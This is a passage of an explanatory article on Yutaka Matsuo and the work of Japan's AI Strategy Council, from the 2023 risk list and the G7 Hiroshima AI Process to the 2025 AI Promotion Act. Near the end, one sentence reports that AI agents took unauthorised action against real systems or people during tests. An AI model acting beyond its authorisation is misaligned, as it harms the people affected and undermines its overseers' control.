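The laboratory released a language model, Weblab-10B, on 18 August 2023. It works in Japanese and English and has 10 billion parameters, the numbers that a network learns in training. Matsuo described it as the best publicly available Japanese model at the time. It was small compared with OpenAI's GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters in 2020. Matsuo doesn't identify in his slides who funded Weblab-10B. GENIAC, the industry ministry's programme of computing power and other help for Japanese model developers, started in February 2024, so it can't have funded this model, though it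 could have supported later ones.

### Matsuo's case to the government

Matsuo made the case for this work in slides for the New Capitalism panel, probably from 2022. He complained that he had called for a focus on deep learning since 2014 but that the state had spread its research money too widely. He argued that American companies were now spending so much that Japan should adopt a "follower strategy" of catching up first and looking for openings along the way. He warned against grand plans that resembled the wartime military's false reports of victory.

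Matsuo's three ways to catch up were training and startups, practical experience, and combining AI with fields where Japan was already strong. He wanted young people to teach other young people, and *kosen* students to start companies in their own regions. He advised against having older teachers simply teach what they knew, and against expecting research to produce innovation. The programme he recommended closely resembled the one his laboratory already ran.

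In February 2023 he told the same panel that digital skills raise pay. His evidence, in Matsuo (2023), was two success stories from the JDLA. A city employee passed both exams, moved to a new digital office and got a raise. An employee at an online travel company used the G test to get a transfer, later changed employers and ended up earning about 1.5 times as much. Both had chosen to study, and the travel company employee already wanted the transfer, so they might have done well without a certificate. The JDLA also selected the stories, so they aren't evidence of what happens to a typical candidate.

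By May 2024 Matsuo was presenting the laboratory's results as part of Japan's national record. In a table comparing Singapore's AI strategy with the Japanese government's, he listed his 23 startups on the Japanese side. He matched Singapore's goal of an AI hub with Hongo, the Tokyo district where the university has its main campus. For Singapore's target of training 15,000 AI specialists, he listed only that the Council or the New Capitalism panel had discussed the subject.

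In his April 2025 slides, Matsuo also used a calculation to argue that Japan has more to gain because of its slow start. He repeated the argument to Prime Minister Ishiba that June. For the calculation, he multiplied each country's GDP by the share of its companies that had not begun digital transformation. For Japan, this gives 52% of $4.3 trillion, or about $2.2 trillion. That is 37% of the American figure, although Japan's economy is only about 15% as large. The calculation assumes that these companies account for a share of GDP equal to their share of companies, and that they could all catch up. Whatever has held them back so far might also slow their use of AI.

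The same slides cite Japan's low wages, which make good AI staff easy to hire, as one reason for foreign interest in the country. This doesn't contradict the success stories, because a trained worker can get a raise even where pay is low. But if low wages are part of Japan's appeal, raising them would weaken it.

He then proposed a way to spread startups outside Tokyo. Local companies would hire local startups to adapt AI for them, because the big Tokyo suppliers charge too much. A startup would begin with jobs worth a few hundred thousand yen and work up to contracts of 10 to 20 million yen. Once its sales reached several hundred million yen, it could aim for a stock market listing, with investment from local banks and power companies, while keeping its head office in the region. Matsuo used wavelogy, D-YOROZU and a third *kosen* firm as examples, but gave no sales figures for them.

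## What the Council produced, from generative AI in 2023 to the law of 2025

On 17 February 2023, less than three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Matsuo spoke to a project team on AI that the ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) had just set up. In his slides, Matsuo predicted that large language models would affect almost all white-collar work, with visible changes in two or three years. He proposed three strategies for Japan:

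- Build its own large language model. This would cost tens of billions of yen, and the leaders would have moved on by the time it was ready, but Matsuo thought the price low for a place in the competition.
- Encourage companies to build services on foreign models. They could serve the home market this way, but would keep paying fees to the models' owners, as app developers pay Apple.
- Get more people to use AI. Because users can give instructions in ordinary language, companies that had been slow to digitise might skip a stage, as African countries adopted mobile phones without first building landlines.

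That April, the team published a white paper on a national strategy for the "new era" of AI. Matsuo had used the same phrase in his talk, but it was common that spring, so it is weak evidence of his influence. The LDP's *AI White Paper 2024* (2024) described the party's 2023 paper as the "Big Bang of AI in Japan".

### The provisional list of issues

The Council first met on 11 May. According to the Cabinet Office's minutes, one member wanted to rely on soft law as far as possible. Another thought that reasonable rules on serious human rights abuses, national security and interference in democracy could help companies by making the law more predictable. A third warned that a state project planned that day would start a year or two later, when the situation would be completely different.

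Fifteen days later, the Council published its first paper, the provisional list of issues (AIに関する暫定的な論点整理). Officials did much of the preparation, and Hideki Murai, who led their team, presented the draft to members and ministers. The members then stayed for two more hours without the ministers, revised the wording and agreed on the final text, according to the Council's minutes (AI戦略会議, 2023).

Matsuo and the other members named seven risks:

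| Risk | Main responses proposed |
|---|---|
| Leaks of confidential information and misuse of personal data | Developers and service providers disclose how they handle data |
| Easier and more sophisticated crime | Apply existing criminal law; develop software that blocks harmful answers |
| Disinformation that destabilises society | Apply existing law on defamation and obstruction of business; develop tools to detect fakes |
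| More sophisticated cyberattacks | Government collects and shares information on cases; use AI for defence |
| AI in schools | Education ministry issues guidelines; schools teach AI literacy |
| Copyright infringement | Government explains current law; experts study the unclear cases |
| Job losses | Government studies the effects; retraining |

Much of the table came from the officials. The Cabinet Office's slides for the first meeting had already listed data leaks, instructions for weapons and fraud, cyberattacks, fake images and output that resembles existing works.

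The members wanted companies to assess their own risks and follow existing law, and the government to consider new rules only where existing ones fell short. They also counted not using AI as a risk, because Japan could become less productive and more dependent on foreign suppliers. Loss of human control over AI isn't among the seven risks. The members mentioned it only indirectly, in an annex on foreign debates that describes the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.

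The Council asked government bodies to be the first to use generative AI, and described ministries' trials with public information. It also wanted better links between public and private data, support for startups, and material to teach people of all ages to use generative AI sensibly.

The members considered computing power and data the state's most important contributions to AI development. Japan had far too few of the specialised chips that train large models and would need electricity to run more of them, so the members suggested regional data centres and renewable power. They wanted national research institutes to lead the assembly of Japanese-language data, and public bodies to open their own data to companies and academics. Developers who received state support would have to accept more responsibility for transparency and safety.

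In his paper for the Council's ninth meeting in May 2024, Matsuo reported a government AI budget of about 164 billion yen, 44% more than the year before. The state was also paying between a third and a half of the cost of major companies' new computing facilities. Not all of this support resulted from the Council's work. In a written speech for its first meeting, the industry minister had already promised to expand a national supercomputer and help companies buy computing power, using money from the previous year's budget.

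### The Hiroshima AI Process

Japan held the presidency of the G7 in 2023 and used it to start negotiations on generative AI. They went through these steps:

- In April, the G7's digital ministers agreed to create a forum on generative AI.
- In May, the leaders met in Hiroshima, launched the process and told ministers to report by the end of the year.
- On 30 May, the working group held its first meeting.
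- On 30 October, the leaders endorsed guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for developers of the most advanced AI systems.
- In December, they endorsed a wider framework, with principles for everyone involved with AI, including users.
- In May 2024, Kishida announced a Friends Group of 49 countries and regions that supported the process.
- In February 2025, a system began under which companies report on how they follow the code.

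Under the code, developers should look for risks before and after releasing a system, publish its capabilities and limits, share information about incidents, protect the system against theft and help users recognise AI-generated content. No authority can punish a company that ignores the code.

G7 governments negotiated the Hiroshima AI Process texts, and their leaders endorsed them. At a Japan Economic Foundation roundtable in April 2024, the moderator, Masakazu Toyoda, overstated the Council's role when he introduced Matsuo as chair of the Council "which compiled the Hiroshima AI Process". In May 2023, the communications minister, Takeaki Matsumoto, had told the Council only that its discussions would be very important as Japan led the talks. The members wrote that they would contribute, but the minutes of their two meetings that month mention no drafting of G7 texts.

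Another speaker at the roundtable, Chizuru Suga of the industry ministry, described the process as Kishida's initiative. She said the communications ministry's earlier work in international AI discussions had earned Japan the trust it needed to chair the talks. Toyoda later credited the Japanese government with putting the process together. The Council's clearest contribution was to give Japan's negotiators an agreed list of issues in time for the working group's first meeting, four days later.

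### The AI Guidelines for Business

Japan's communications and industry ministries had separate AI guidelines, all written before ChatGPT. Ichikawa (2025), in *Norms in New Technological Domains*, writes that the Council instructed the two ministries in June 2023 to merge and update them. The Council was an advisory panel, so it could only request this.

The ministries drafted the text. Suga said that more than 100 experts joined a mailing list to discuss it. The Council discussed a draft at the end of 2023, the ministries took public comments, and the Council approved the final text in writing. The ministries published it on 19 April 2024.

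The guidelines address companies that develop AI, companies that provide AI systems or services, and companies that use AI in their work. They don't cover private users. They draw on the G7 code and, like it, carry no penalties.

In December 2023, the government also used the Council to announce an AI Safety Institute, a month after the United Kingdom and the United States announced theirs. The institute opened in February 2024 to study how to test AI systems for safety.

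### From guidelines to a law

The LDP made the first detailed proposal for a law. In February 2024, its project team outlined a bill that would have required developers of advanced AI to notify the government and report to it. Ichikawa thinks the party worried less about harm in Japan than about foreign criticism if advanced AI caused trouble and Japan had no adequate law.

The Cabinet Office presented a discussion paper on AI regulation to the Council on 22 May 2024, the day after the EU gave its AI law final approval. The minutes, AI戦略会議 (2024), record broad agreement with the paper's approach of using soft law as much as possible and considering legal regulation for high-risk AI. One member wanted the government to define "high-risk" before further debate. Another asked for incentives to follow the guidelines. A member also warned that officials needed more expertise of their own to avoid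 regulatory capture, in which regulated companies end up steering the regulator.

The AI Institutional Study Group, which Matsuo also chaired, took up the question that August. Its deputy chair was Akiko Murakami, head of the AI Safety Institute. After Kishida left the first meeting, the members debated how much law Japan needed (AI戦略会議, 2024). One member, who had explained the business guidelines to foreign companies, said they lost interest when they learned there were no penalties. The same member said that the major companies did comply, but that Japan also needed legal power to obtain information. Another feared developers would have no reason to work in Japan if its rules were stricter than America's.

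One member suggested a middle course in which developers would report on how they managed risk, both regularly and after any serious incident. Companies that only provided or used AI would stay under existing laws and the guidelines.

Matsuo passed on the Council members' views to the group, including that some wanted a modest legal framework in place before any future emergency. He himself said only that Japan had to balance risk and innovation, and promised to work towards an interim report that autumn. The group then held hearings, including one in September with a Google policy official. It finished the report the following February, when it met with the Council for half an hour, according to the minutes, AI戦略会議 (2025).

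### What the AI Promotion Act requires

Minoru Kiuchi, the minister responsible, said at the Council's June 2025 meeting that the government had based its AI bill on the interim report of 4 February. Parliament had passed the bill on 28 May, and the Act came fully into force on 1 September.

Most of the duties fall on the government. It must set up a headquarters of all cabinet ministers under the prime minister and adopt a basic plan for AI. It must also support research and shared facilities, train people, issue guidelines that fit international norms, and study cases in which AI has infringed people's rights. After such a case, officials can give companies guidance and advice.

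Companies have a general duty to cooperate with the government's measures, but the Act sets no penalties for failing to do so. They don't need a licence to develop or release a model. Other laws still apply, including the criminal code and the laws on copyright, personal data and particular industries.

The headquarters, the plan, the guidelines and the investigations follow recommendations in the interim report. The report also advised limiting legal restrictions to problems that companies' voluntary efforts couldn't be expected to solve, which helps explain why the Act contains no new bans. Support for shared facilities and training was already on the Council's 2023 list.

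The Act doesn't require developers to report, although both the LDP's project team and a member of the study group had proposed compulsory reporting. The government can ask a developer about its safety measures, but under this Act it can't punish a refusal to answer.

### Matsuo's own view

Matsuo himself spoke more about Japan's prospects than about regulation. At the JEF roundtable, he called Japan "completely behind the rest of the world in the digital field". As in his earlier "follower strategy", he wanted the country to wait for an opening, and he thought it was making the best available moves in the meantime. At the Council's ninth meeting, according to Murai, he said that Japan had been losing 20 to 80 and was now losing 30 to 70. He was partly judging his own work, and the minutes give no basis for the numbers.

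Matsuo told the roundtable that the EU had chosen strong regulation and the United States innovation, while Japan and the United Kingdom were balancing the two. He didn't say whether Japan needed an AI law. He treated risk mainly as a technical problem, and asked for research on models' training data and on how to stop dangerous or discriminatory output. When Toyoda asked about a "singularity", at which AI surpasses human intelligence, Matsuo preferred to start with what current systems could do for industry.

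He was more specific about legal uncertainty. If a Japanese company trains a model on a server in Singapore, a lawyer may be unable to rule out that Singapore's copyright law applies. If the training data might still contain traces of personal information, a lawyer may be unable to rule out that the whole model counts as personal information. Matsuo thought the danger in the Singapore case was close to zero, but an employee who might be blamed would still stop the project. He wanted the government to set precedents and publish legal opinions that such employees could rely on, which fits the Council's preference for soft law.

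His paper for the ninth meeting also contains a long list of industrial proposals. He suggested using language models to convert patient records between hospitals' incompatible systems, and training AI when renewable power stations produce more electricity than the grid needs. In 2016, he and the rest of the JSAI Ethics Committee had considered military use of AI unthinkable in Japan, but in this paper he proposed a company to help startups win defence contracts and suggested that language models could propose defence operations. He added that the role of universities and researchers in such work needed careful thought.

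Matsuo's proposal for robots is the one most likely to have directly influenced policy. He wanted Japan to build a shared platform for data on how robots move and what they sense, so that developers could train better models. Murai promised to study with the ministries how to put the paper's ideas into practice. The industry ministry's robotics data project, under way by June 2025, resembles this proposal. But Google and its research partners were already pooling robot data, as Matsuo noted in the paper, so the ministry could have taken the idea from them.

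### Weak safeguards and copyright

The most common objection to the Council's approach is that it depends on goodwill. Ichikawa points out that guidelines often fail to reach small companies and that malicious users ignore them. Ichikawa also doubts that the government has enough officials who understand AI to carry out the Act, since the few it has are mostly in two ministries.

Defenders reply that soft law works better in Japan than it might elsewhere. According to Ichikawa, most Japanese companies comply with government guidelines because of the customary relationship between industry and the state. Japan also regulates some uses of AI, such as self-driving vehicles, under the laws for particular industries. One Council member argued in June 2025 that officials could raise problems earlier if they had no penalties to impose.

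These replies are persuasive for established Japanese companies, but foreign developers build the most capable models and have no such relationship with Japanese ministries. Japan is not alone in having no law that requires these developers to have their models evaluated. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) compares places that have no frontier developer of their own, and finds no such law in any of them outside the EU. It also cites a reason to want one: in July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported 19 events in which AI agents took unauthorised action against real systems or people during tests.

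The copyright dispute is about training AI on copyrighted works, which Japanese law generally allows without permission, as JST explains. Publishing or selling an AI-generated image can still infringe copyright if the image resembles an existing work and derives from it. At the Council's May 2023 meeting, one member thought these rules balanced the interests of creators and developers well. Another broadly agreed but was willing to discuss a scheme to pay rights holders.

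Creators remained unhappy. The government responded mainly by explaining the existing law in more detail, and didn't change the rule on training. A member pointed out in June 2025 that foreign companies can also use the rule to train on Japanese manga and anime and compete with the people who made them. This weakens the case for the rule as a way to help Japanese AI companies. Matsuo's 2024 paper includes a possible longer-term answer, a platform on which people could use AI to build on existing works while the original creators got paid, though he left open how the payments would work.

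### After the Act

The ministers' headquarters took over the political direction of AI policy in September 2025, and a new expert panel chaired by Matsuo replaced the Council. The cabinet adopted the first basic plan that December. By April 2026, the LDP was preparing a proposal to invest 1 trillion yen in AI for science and technology over five years and train more than 3,000 experts, according to Asia Economy's *LDP to Invest 1 Trillion Yen in AI Development Over 5 Years*. The party wanted the government to include the proposal in a revised plan that summer.

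Matsuo also took on a wider role in economic policy. Sanae Takaichi, who had attended the Council's early meetings as science minister, became prime minister in October 2025. Her government created the Japan Growth Strategy Council to direct public and private investment, and Matsuo joined as an expert member. AI and semiconductors come first among the new council's 17 priority fields, according to the Matsuo Lab's *The materials of the "Japan Growth Strategy Council" (1st meeting)*.

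He is also one of the 40 members of the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. They serve in a personal capacity and assess the evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, but don't tell governments which policies to adopt.
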